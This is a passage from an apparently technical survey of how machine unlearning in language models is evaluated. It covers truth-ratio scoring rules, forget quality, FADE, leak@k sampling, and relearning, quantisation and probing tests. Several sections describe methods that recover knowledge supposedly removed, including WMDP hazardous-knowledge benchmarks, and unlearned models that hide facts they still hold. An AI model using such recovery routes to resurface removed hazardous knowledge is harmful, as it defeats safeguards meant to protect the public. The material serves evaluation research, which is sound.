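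In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at a model near chance, the 7B Zephyr, which scored 26% on WMDP's biosecurity questions after NPO. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. They also drew repeated answers to the original four-option questions and counted a question as leaked if any answer was right, but the score stayed at 26% however many they drew. If the model had been choosing evenly among the four letters, 16 draws would have included the right one 99% of the time, so it probably kept giving the same letter. Without options, it wrote gibberish. The model therefore seems to have scored 26% because it could no longer choose among the options, and that score doesn't show whether it still had the knowledge.

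### Entropy

Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right. If the knowing model's probabilities for 1965 and 1961 were swapped, it would be confidently wrong, but its entropy would still be 0.415. A retrained model can also be confident in a wrong guess, so low entropy doesn't prove knowledge. In the table, the avoiding model's entropy of 1.105 and the retrained model's 1.280 are both somewhat below the maximum, and these values don't show which model is avoiding the answer.

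Some papers also use the word for a different quantity. The "token entropy" in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* measures how varied the words of a finished answer are:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{-\sum_i f_i \log_2 f_i}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $f_i$ is the fraction of them that are token $i$. An answer of four different words scores 1, and one word repeated four times scores 0. If a model prints one letter over and over, as the maximum-entropy model did, its output has a token entropy of zero even if its next-token entropy is close to the maximum. The paper uses token entropy to detect repetitive text in answers to retained questions, not to test whether a model has forgotten a fact.

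### The truth ratio and its scoring rules

The truth ratio compares the right answer with wrong ones, so it can separate the avoiding model from the uniform one. For a question $q$, a paraphrased right answer $\tilde a$ and a set $W$ of wrong answers, Maini and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{TR} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid q)^{1/|w|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $|w|$ is the number of tokens in $w$. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrase and five wrong answers that keep the same sentence pattern. The ratio uses a paraphrase because training inflates the probability of the original wording. A ratio near zero means that the model strongly prefers the right answer, and a very large one means that it strongly prefers the wrong ones. Both reveal the fact.

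Scoring rules differ in how they treat large ratios. The form 1 − min(TR, 1/TR) scores ratios of 1/10 and 10 the same, so it gives the avoiding model 0.997, where zero is best. The form max(0, 1 − TR) scores every ratio above one as zero, so the avoiding model gets the same perfect score as the uniform one, and overshoot counts as success.

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* uses the first form on the forget set, while Li, Wang and colleagues use the second. Maini and colleagues originally listed the unmodified ratio for the forget set and reserved max(0, 1 − TR) for questions where the model should still prefer the right answer.

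Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, presented a shared library of unlearning methods and tests that now also maintains TOFU. They attribute the form with min(TR, 1/TR) to Maini and colleagues, but use a third one themselves, because they wanted to measure how much knowledge remains:

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right}) + P(\text{wrong})}$$

This score equals 1/(1 + TR) when the wrong probability is the average over $W$. It is about 0.5 for ignorant models and 0.003 for the avoiding model, so an evaluator who treats lower as better will prefer avoidance to ignorance. Dorna and colleagues combined this score with three others into a measure of forgetting on TOFU, where a higher value means less sign of the facts. Gradient difference scored 0.97 and the retrained model 0.31. They describe gradient difference as forgetting too aggressively, and suggest stopping unlearning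 once a model behaves as it would without the forget set.

Even the form that penalises overshoot doesn't give ignorance a perfect score. The retrained model's guesses produce truth ratios of 0.5, 0.78, 1.33 and 3, and because each departure from one is penalised, its average penalty is 0.41, compared with 0 for the uniform model. A user reported a similar result in *The implementation of Truth Ratio and Probability is different from the definition*, a GitHub discussion of TOFU's code. A Phi model that had never seen TOFU had an average truth ratio of 0.759, compared with about 0.5 for the fine-tuned and unlearned models, and the user concluded that about 0.75 was the best attainable value. If the code averaged min(TR, 1/TR), as the discussion suggests, ordinary variation between questions would be enough to keep the average below one. Another contributor defended that operation but objected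 that the ratio treats one paraphrase differently from all the other answers.

Dorna and colleagues tested how well various measures detect knowledge. They trained 30 models on the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set, presented in different formats, and 30 on similar data without those facts. They calculated each measure's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random model trained on the facts above a random one that wasn't (0.5 is chance). The truth ratio scored 0.95, answer probability 0.82 and ROUGE 0.79. None of the 60 models had unlearned anything, so the result doesn't show how well the truth ratio would separate ignorance from avoidance.

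The ranking changed when *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the exercise with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which processes images as well as text. The truth ratio scored 0.814, lower than answer probability. The best measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which TOFU uses for forget quality.

### Forget quality

Forget quality in TOFU is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most $t$ in the unlearned model with the same share in the retrained model, for every value of $t$. The largest gap between the two shares is the statistic $D$, which determines the p-value. Researchers often report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value.

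In the example, the avoiding model fails with $D = 1$ because its ratios are all larger than any of the retrained model's. The knowing model fails because its ratios are all smaller. The uniform model also fails, with $D = 0.5$ and a p-value of about 0.00007, because its ratios are all exactly one, while half of the retrained model's are below one and half are above. Failing the test therefore shows that a model differs from the retrained one, but not that it still has the facts.

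The p-value also depends heavily on the size of the forget set. With $D = 0.2$, it is about 0.40 for the 40 questions in TOFU's 1% task and about 0.0000002 for the 400 in its 10% task, so a method can look much worse on the larger task even when the gap between the distributions is the same.

A model can also improve its forget quality while still reciting the answers. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget 1% of TOFU. Forget quality, measured as the logarithm of the p-value, rose from −20.73 to −5.03. But when they asked about one author's parents, the model still replied, word for word, that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. When they calculated forget quality with the original answers instead of the paraphrases, it was −31.05.

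A value of −5.03 is still a clear failure, since the usual 5% threshold corresponds to −1.30. The choice of reference answers alone moved the result by 26 points, so it would be a mistake to treat the rise of almost 16 as a measure of how much the model had forgotten.

### The silent model that scored 0 and 10

Entesari and colleagues summarise forgetting on TOFU with a harmonic mean of three quantities, where $p$ is the probability of the answer and $r$ its ROUGE overlap:

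$$\text{forget success} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-r} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{TR}}}$$

They cite TOFU for the truth ratio but don't say which form of it they scored. They probably used min(TR, 1/TR), because they describe forget success as lying between 0 and 1, and the unmodified ratio has no upper limit.

Llama 3.1 8B stopped producing any text in response to forget-set questions after unlearning with gradient difference. Its forget success, which is computed by a formula, was 0, the worst possible score, but a language model judging the same answers gave it 10 out of 10 for forgetting. Gemma 7B's results were almost the same, with 0 from the formula and 9.99 from the judge.

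The judge compared each response with the reference answer, and an empty response contains none of it. Answer probability and ROUGE were consistent with the judge's result, since both $1-p$ and $1-r$ would be close to one. The score was zero because the truth ratio component was zero, and a harmonic mean is zero if any component is. An ordinary average of 1, 1 and 0 would have been 0.67.

The truth ratio uses the probabilities of answers written in advance, not the text that the model generates. The model's failure to produce text therefore can't be the whole reason its truth ratio was essentially zero, which is the explanation Entesari and colleagues give. If a model puts almost all its probability on stopping immediately and divides the rest evenly between right and wrong answers, its truth ratio is one and its forget success is close to one. For the ratio to be essentially zero, either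 the tiny remaining probability must have been split very unevenly between right and wrong answers, or rounding must have distorted the ratio.

Rounding is a plausible explanation. Cho and colleagues' gradient-difference model, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, gave ten plausible answers to one TOFU question negative log-probabilities between 1,320 and 1,704. For sentences of about a dozen tokens, that is at least 100 nats per token, or a per-token probability of roughly $10^{-44}$ or less. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can barely represent numbers that small, so a ratio of two of them means little.

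Neither score shows whether the silent model lacked the facts. The retrained Llama model, which had never learned them, got a forget success of 0.69 and a judge's score of 7.5. If the aim is to match that model, a judge's score of 10 is too high and a forget success of 0 is too low.

### Comparing whole distributions

Cho and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need reference answers. They call it Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE). It samples answers from both the retrained and the unlearned model, and checks how probable each model finds the other's answers. With $p_R$ for the retrained model, $p_U$ for the unlearned one and $x$ for a sampled answer,

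$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_R}\left[\log\frac{p_R(x)}{p_U(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_U}\left[\log\frac{p_U(x)}{p_R(x)}\right]$$

FADE is the sum of the KL divergences between two models' outputs in both directions. The researchers estimate each divergence from 100 sampled answers per question. Because retraining involves chance, they also calculate FADE between models retrained with three different random seeds and use the result as a baseline for what a perfect method could achieve.

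On the Aidan Li question, FADE is 2.53 for the knowing model, 1.35 for the avoiding one and 0.23 for the uniform one. The uniform model's score is low only because the example's vocabulary consists of four plausible years. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the first term of FADE alone would be 9.1 for a uniform output, so the uniform model would be further from the retrained model than the knowing model is.

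Cho and colleagues tested five methods on Llama 3.1 8B: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, direct preference optimization (DPO) toward refusals, and inverted hinge loss (IHL), which lowers the probability of the right token and raises that of the most likely alternative. None came close to the baseline. Gradient ascent and gradient difference moved the model further from the retrained one as training continued, while NPO and DPO often levelled off well short of it. IHL had nearly perfect forget quality when forgetting 10% of the authors, but still had a large gap on FADE.

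The sampled answers help explain the gap. Asked for the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, three retrained models all gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a high probability, with negative log-probabilities between 0.9 and 1.9. The figure was 29.9 for the NPO model and 2,112 for the gradient-ascent model, both of which wrote gibberish instead. So the unlearned models had lost both the right answer and the plausible wrong ones that an ignorant model would give.

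The researchers found the same pattern in image generators that had unlearned van Gogh's style. Models retrained without it consistently drew in some other recognisable style. Two unlearning methods produced images that a classifier almost never recognised as van Gogh's, but FADE rose from 108 before unlearning to 209 with one method and 328 with the other. FADE between retrained models was about 2.

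However, a high FADE value doesn't show what is wrong, because gibberish, refusal and a correct answer can all produce one. The DPO model's most likely responses to the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father included both a refusal, "My understanding doesn't cover that subject", and the fact it was supposed to forget, "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer". FADE also requires a retrained model, so evaluators can't use it when retraining is too expensive.

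### Rewording the question

All these measurements can miss a fact that the model outputs only when asked in a different way, and TOFU tests forgetting with the same questions used for unlearning.

In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Stickland, simply rewording the questions raised unlearned models' scores as much as tenfold. Dorna and colleagues cite this result as their reason for using paraphrased questions in their own tests.

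The wording of the answer also matters, as the gap between Cho and colleagues' two forget-quality values showed. One of Dorna and colleagues' tests starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:" and measures the ROUGE overlap of what follows. Its AUC was 0.83, slightly better than ordinary ROUGE's 0.79.

Each new wording also gives an ignorant model another chance to guess correctly. If its guesses are independent, a model choosing among four years has a 94% chance of answering at least one of ten wordings correctly. Evaluators who count a fact as remembered after a single correct answer need to know how often a retrained model would give one.

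### Sampling more than one answer

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable token. If a model gives 1961 a probability of 0.40 and 1965 a probability of 0.39, greedy decoding outputs 1961 every time. A deployed chatbot normally samples its answers, so a user would see 1965 in about two out of five replies.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ sampled answers. If an answer either leaks the fact or doesn't, and $c$ of $n$ samples leak it, an unbiased estimate is

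$$\text{leak@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The model answered each question 200 times. If just one of those answers leaks, leak@128 is 0.64, so the measure is very sensitive to rare leaks.

The table shows their results for Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, with answers sampled from the full distribution. A sampled answer leaks if a second model classifies it as implying the true answer. BLUR-NPO is a later variant of NPO. RULE, the researchers' own method, samples answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. Here it uses gradient difference as the objective.

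| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The retrained model also "leaks" on 62% of questions within 128 tries, although it never saw the facts, so NPO's 0.745 is evidence of only a modest excess. One of the paper's examples is a question about a bus route to the Polish town of Hel, which was renumbered from 666 to 669. NPO's greedy answer didn't contain the new number, but the most revealing of 64 samples did. The same was true of the retrained model, which could have guessed a number close to the old one.

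Names are harder to guess. When researchers asked the retrained model 128 times for an author born in Tel Aviv on a particular date, its most revealing answer was a wrong name, Amos Golan. The NPO model also gave that name when it sampled only from its most likely tokens, but it produced the right name, Moshe Ben-David, when it sampled from the full distribution.

Reisizadeh and colleagues count RULE's 0.041 as the best result in the table. But a score so far below the retrained model's 0.622 could also mean that the model avoids the right answers. In the Aidan Li example, the avoiding model would have a 12% chance of stating 1965 at least once in 128 samples, compared with 72% for an ignorant model that spread its guesses evenly over 100 plausible years.

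## Can the fact be brought back by changing the weights?

One way to look for a hidden fact is to change the weights and see whether the fact returns. Relearning tests do this with a short round of extra training. If the model starts answering that Aidan Li was born in 1965 after only a few steps, the weights probably held that fact all along.

But the extra training can itself teach the model the fact. If the data include the sentence "Aidan Li was born in 1965", any model will soon give that answer, even one that was never trained on the name before. Evaluators can avoid this problem by training on other facts that don't reveal the one they are testing, or check for it by giving the same training to a model that never learned the fact. They can also change the weights without using any data about the fact.

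### Retraining on independent facts

Deeb and Roger retrained models on facts other than the ones they tested. They collected facts that nobody could guess from one another, unlearned all of them, and split them at random into a set T for retraining and a set V for testing. Each dataset had five groups of 157 facts, with four groups (628 facts) in T and one in V. Learning that Alla Nelles was born in 1936 can't teach a model when Aidan Li was born, but it may undo a general suppression of birth years. If the model can then give Li's birth year, the year must have come from the weights.

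Three of the datasets contain facts that Llama 3 8B learned in pretraining, its original training on a huge body of text. They cover the years of major 20th-century events and questions from MMLU and WMDP. To limit the overlap between T and V, the researchers kept each MMLU subject on one side of the split and cut WMDP's 3,260 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions to 785. The fourth dataset contains the random birthdays, which they had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

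They tested gradient difference, RMU, and training on random incorrect answers. The last trains the model on every wrong option for a question. With three wrong options, its loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of one third and the right answer zero, as the avoiding model did in the earlier example. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained questions fell by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

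The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

For facts from pretraining, it was above 88% with all three methods. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On the event years, even when RMU was strong enough to push retained accuracy down to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

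The recovery rate overstates how much knowledge has returned because guessing also earns points. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model scores 80% after retraining. A recovery rate of 88% then means the unlearned model scores 70.4%. Chance is 25%, so the original model is 55 points above it and the unlearned one 45.4, which means about 83% of the knowledge has come back. A model that had lost all the knowledge and only guessed would still have a recovery rate of 31%.

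### Why the birthdays came out differently

For the random birthdays, recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, recovery below 35% means an accuracy of at most about 35%. A control model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% at best, and sampling error alone could account for up to 5.5 points either way.

The first version of Deeb and Roger's paper reported recovery rates above 88% for the birthdays as well. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to notice that a few names appeared more than once with different birth years. When they replaced the duplicates, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers held up against retraining. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. If so, tests that teach a model invented facts and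 then unlearn them, as TOFU does, may make unlearning look more robust than it would be on facts from pretraining.

Retraining might also have failed to bring out birthdays that were still there. This is less likely given the results from the model in which Deeb and Roger deliberately left the birthdays in frozen layers. On the corrected data, gradient difference cut that model's accuracy to 35% on the forgotten birthdays, compared with 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on T raised the 35% to 83%. (The 32% and 92% given earlier come from the first version.) So retraining can expose hidden birthdays even when the model has learned to withhold only some people's. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that the ordinary gradient-difference run removed the birthdays.

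A high score after retraining does put a floor under the information in the weights. If a question has $K$ equally likely answers and the error rate is $e$, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives an average per fact of at least

$$I \ge \log_2 K - H_b(e) - e\log_2(K-1)$$

where $H_b(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. With four options, the full answer is 2 bits. An accuracy of 35% shows only that the weights hold at least 0.04 bits, whereas 83% shows at least 1.07. There is no corresponding ceiling. The weights could hold both bits while the model scores 25%, because this particular retraining didn't reach them.

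Failure to recover a fact therefore doesn't prove that it is gone. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network, so that restoring the facts in T doesn't restore those in V. Retraining can also fail because too few training settings were tried. When Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make a model hard to fine-tune on harmful material, they had to search widely over training settings before retraining worked as well as it did on the original model.

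### When the test supplies the answer

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests add new information to the model and then count it as knowledge the model failed to forget. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each fictional author. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, though the model could not have known those answers before fine-tuning.

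The researchers blame spurious correlations in the data. Because one language model wrote the invented biographies, they may well follow patterns that help a test-taker pick the right option. With ten questions per author, splitting the data by question would also let the same author appear on both sides of the split. Whatever the cause, a relearning test on TOFU needs a never-taught model for comparison, because a rise in accuracy alone shows little.

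This objection doesn't easily apply to all the earlier findings. Deeb and Roger's control shows that it has little force for the random birthdays. They have no such control for facts from pretraining, because retraining Llama 3 without those facts is impractical, but it's hard to see how the years of some events could teach a model the years of hundreds of others. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. After training on just five examples from the retain set, which could hardly have taught it the missing answers, the model scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%.

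Feng and colleagues extend the argument to attacks that leave the weights unchanged and search for a string of tokens to put before every question. A prefix of 100 tokens from a 32,000-token vocabulary can encode about 1,500 bits. By the formula above, answering 55% of almost 1,300 four-option questions correctly takes about 0.29 bits per question, or some 380 bits in all, so the prefix can encode about four times as much as the attack needs. Their estimate of about 1,430 bits is too high because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right.

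A prefix can be large enough to store the answers without containing them. The attack found its prefix using fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to most of the answers. But it steered the unlearned model's internal activations toward the original model's, so the answers could have come from the original model.

To show that a prefix can add knowledge, the researchers trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted to them. They used seven questions to search for a prefix on that model, then gave the prefix to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have contained answers from the overfitted model, or it may just have helped a small model choose among the answer letters. Testing a prefix found on a model that hadn't seen the answers would have helped distinguish these explanations.

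Their results also depend heavily on the format. With an optimised prefix, accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 53.9% when they scored the most probable letter and 26.3% when they checked answers the model wrote freely. Fine-tuning restored the original accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, particularly after NPO. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when its data had the same format as the unlearning data.

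Feng and colleagues draw two principles from this. "Minimal information injection" means a test should add as little information as possible to the model, and they suggest that evaluators set and report a limit on the amount. "Downstream task awareness" means a test should cover the ways people will use the model, with results reported for each format. They also recommend checking whether a short prompt can make the model reproduce a much longer training text. If it can, unlearning has failed, though a negative result is inconclusive.

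### Rounding the weights

One change to the weights adds no information about the forget set at all. Developers often store weights with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory, which is called quantisation. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits, and the maximum is over a block of weights. If the largest weight is 200, the grid points are 25 apart with 4 bits and about 1.6 apart with 8. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, rounding to 4 bits turns both values into 25 and erases the change, while rounding to 8 bits turns them into 29.7 and 32.8. A small change survives 4-bit rounding only if it moves the weight past the midpoint between two grid points.

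Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, because developers use low learning rates and a retain term to protect the model's other abilities. The table shows their scores for word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter books in MUSE.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
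| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with KL retain term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary retain term | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO with KL retain term | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO with ordinary retain term | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

Rounding damages the original model too, so 75.6 should be compared with the rounded original's score of 85.3, and it is 89% of that score. Across the methods with a retain term, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Two 4-bit methods that use general text to reduce rounding errors gave nearly the same results on MUSE's news articles.

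This is unusually clear evidence of hiding. Simple rounding uses only the weights, so any knowledge that comes back must already have been in them, and the retrained model's score hardly changed. However, failing to recover knowledge this way doesn't show that unlearning worked. Gradient ascent without a retain term still scored zero at 4 bits, but it had also destroyed knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

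The explanation depends on how far unlearning moves the weights, whichever objective is used. A uniform-target objective that moved them as little would therefore presumably leave the fact just as recoverable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' main experiments don't test this, because they cover only gradient ascent and NPO.

The proposed remedy is to use a higher learning rate and update only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. With NPO and an ordinary retain term, word-for-word recall then stayed at 0.0 after 4-bit rounding. The corresponding gradient-ascent model also became robust, but its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2 in the process.

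### Loss-raising and uniform-target objectives compared

Few studies directly compare the two kinds of objective under relearning. Lee and colleagues tested gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU in the same way. They trained one small model on English and Korean and then unlearned Korean, and trained another on arithmetic and then unlearned multiplication and division.

The Korean results match the earlier calculation of how far each objective can raise the loss. Gradient difference raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 nats to between 31 and 35, depending on the learning rate. Maximum entropy raised it to between 11.3 and 12.4. These models use the Gemma tokenizer, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so an exactly uniform output would have a loss of 12.45. The loss on English barely changed under either objective. The two objectives had similar effects on arithmetic. At comparable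 settings, both left accuracy below 2% on multiplication and division and at about 80% on addition and subtraction.

Lee and colleagues then trained every model on the forgotten material for 500 steps. This training can itself teach the material, so for comparison they also gave it to a model trained from the start without that material. Both unlearned models learned much faster than the comparison model. Raising the loss to almost three times the uniform level had not made the ability hard to restore. They plot these results as curves and don't single out either objective as more robust. They also tested broad skills, and a single fact may behave differently.

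In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared gradient ascent and NPO with random labels, which trains the model on random tokens in place of the true ones. If those tokens are drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, the average loss is the cross-entropy to a uniform target. The researchers trained Yi-6B to forget arXiv abstracts and GitHub code in 100 successive requests, then briefly retrained it on the whole forget set. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

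| Learning rate and method | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: gradient ascent | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Low: NPO | 51.0 | 82.7 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| Low: random labels | 0.1 | 80.8 | 0.4 | 65.3 |
| High: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| High: NPO | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| High: random labels | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

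The low rate here is $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and the high one is $3 \times 10^{-5}$. At the low rate, all three methods ended above the original accuracy on the forget set. Xu, Yue and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have strengthened features tied to the forgotten data. A simpler explanation is that the models had just been trained on the test material again, but without a comparison model that never learned the material, we can't tell how much that contributed.

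The retain columns are more informative. After unlearning with random labels, retraining on only forget-set texts raised accuracy on the retain set from 0.4% to 65.3%. Brief training on other texts could hardly have rebuilt all that knowledge, so most of it must have survived in the weights. At the high rate, models unlearned with gradient ascent or random labels recovered little, but they had lost everything else too.

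The learning rate mattered far more in this experiment than the choice between raising the loss and flattening the output. The result is weak evidence about which objective better resists relearning. Neither study unlearned facts with uniform targets and then retrained the model on independent facts, which would be the most informative experiment for a fact like Aidan Li's year of birth.

### Measuring how long relearning takes

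Many relearning tests report accuracy after a fixed amount of training. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, instead add up the model's remaining error over the whole course of relearning. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights after training on the forget set for time $t$, let $\Phi$ be the error on that set, and let $\Phi^*$ be its value once training has converged. The relearning convergence delay is

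$$\mathrm{RCD} = \int_0^\infty \big(\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi^*\big)\,dt$$

In practice, they replace the integral with a sum over a limited number of training steps. For gradient descent on a convex loss $\mathcal{L}$, they prove that

$$\mathrm{RCD} \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*\big)$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss at the unlearned weights $\theta_0$, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss after convergence. A high ratio of curvatures makes gradient descent slow.

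The measure depends on both how far a model's error has to fall and how fast it falls, which complicates any comparison of the two kinds of objective. Suppose the error shrinks exponentially at rate $k$ from an initial gap $G$, so that the delay is $G/k$. If we take 3.5 nats as the final loss on Korean, the initial gap could be about 31.7 nats for Lee and colleagues' gradient-difference model and 8.9 nats for their maximum-entropy model. At the same rate of relearning, the first model's delay would be more than three times as long, even though each model would close half of its gap in the same time. Using the error rate for $\Phi$ instead of the loss would remove most of that difference.

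Tran and Woo based an unlearning method on the bound. It uses gradient ascent to raise the loss, mixes random noise into the weights at every step to slow relearning, and uses ordinary training to protect the retain set. Raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the delay itself, and the proofs assume a convexity that neural networks lack. Their experiments used image classifiers and image generators, so it's unclear how well the measure works for facts in language models.

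### Unlearning that is meant to survive further training

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, propose a method called JensUn that neither raises the loss without limit nor flattens the output. It trains the model to answer "No idea", using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output $P$ and the target $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

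The JSD loss can't exceed $\log 2$ per token, and its gradient starts small. If the model gives the target token a probability $q$, the total size of the gradient over all the logits is $2(1-q)$ for the usual KL loss and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ for JSD. At $q = 0.001$, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. The retain term, which keeps outputs close to the original model's, has no gradient at the start. A KL loss on the forget set therefore changes the model sharply before the retain term can counteract it, whereas with JSD the gradients of the two terms grow together.

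The researchers tested JensUn on 100 questions about little-known historical facts that Llama 3.2 3B had learned in pretraining. They tried 15 paraphrases of every question, with and without unrelated questions and answers before it, and counted the fact as forgotten only if a judge model found every answer wrong. The original model scored 76% on this worst-case measure. The table shows the scores after 400 steps of unlearning, and again after further training on unrelated text or on the retain set.

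| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated text | After retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL loss | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

JensUn also did the least damage, and a judge model rated its general responses about as good as the original model's. After only 200 steps of unlearning, however, training on the retain set raised its score from 0% to 23%. So the weights still held many of the facts at that stage, and the extra 200 steps either removed them or made them harder to recover.

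RMU's results show why the choice of retraining data matters. Its score barely moved after training on unrelated text, but when Deeb and Roger trained on other forgotten facts, they recovered most of what RMU had suppressed. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on JensUn, using questions on five topics. After 1,000 steps of training on the forgotten questions from two topics, the model answered 15% of those from the other three. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits recovered nothing. These are good results for a method that trains a refusal, but it's hard to say how much of the resistance is due to JensUn without the same test on rival methods or on a model that never knew the facts.

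Xu, Yue and colleagues found a weaker case of what they call "seemingly irreversible" forgetting. They combined gradient difference with a technique that updates only the most influential weights. In one setting, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5% after training on unrelated data. But accuracy on the retained data also fell by 14 points. They also did not retrain these models on forgotten examples, although in their main experiments retraining on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

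Lee and colleagues take a more drastic approach and replace the old weights. They train a new, randomly initialised model to copy the outputs of an unlearned one. The copy behaves the same way but relearns far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that never saw the forgotten data. A cheaper version damages the unlearned weights $\theta$ and then repairs them by the same copying:

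$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. The larger $\alpha$ is, the less of the old weights remains, and the more computation the repair takes. At its strongest, this matched the robustness of retraining on the language and arithmetic tasks for 60 to 80% of the computation. On WMDP, where the researchers could afford to repair the model on only a tiny fraction of its original amount of training data, it slowed relearning but lowered MMLU accuracy by almost 5%, a trade-off that some rival methods equalled.

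## Do the model's internal activations still carry the fact?

Probing examines a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes from a prompt and passes to the next, without changing the weights as relearning tests do to check whether a fact returns. If a layer's activations for questions like "When was Aidan Li born?" differ systematically between people born in 1965 and people born in 1958, the birth year has reached that layer, whatever the model outputs.

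### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that an evaluator trains to predict some property from the activations. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(A h + c)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector at one layer. Training adjusts only $A$ and $c$, and the model itself stays fixed. To look for birth years, the evaluator would collect activations for questions about many people, train the probe on some of them and test it on the others. If each question has four equally likely years, accuracy well above 25% would mean that the layer encodes the year in a form that one matrix can read.

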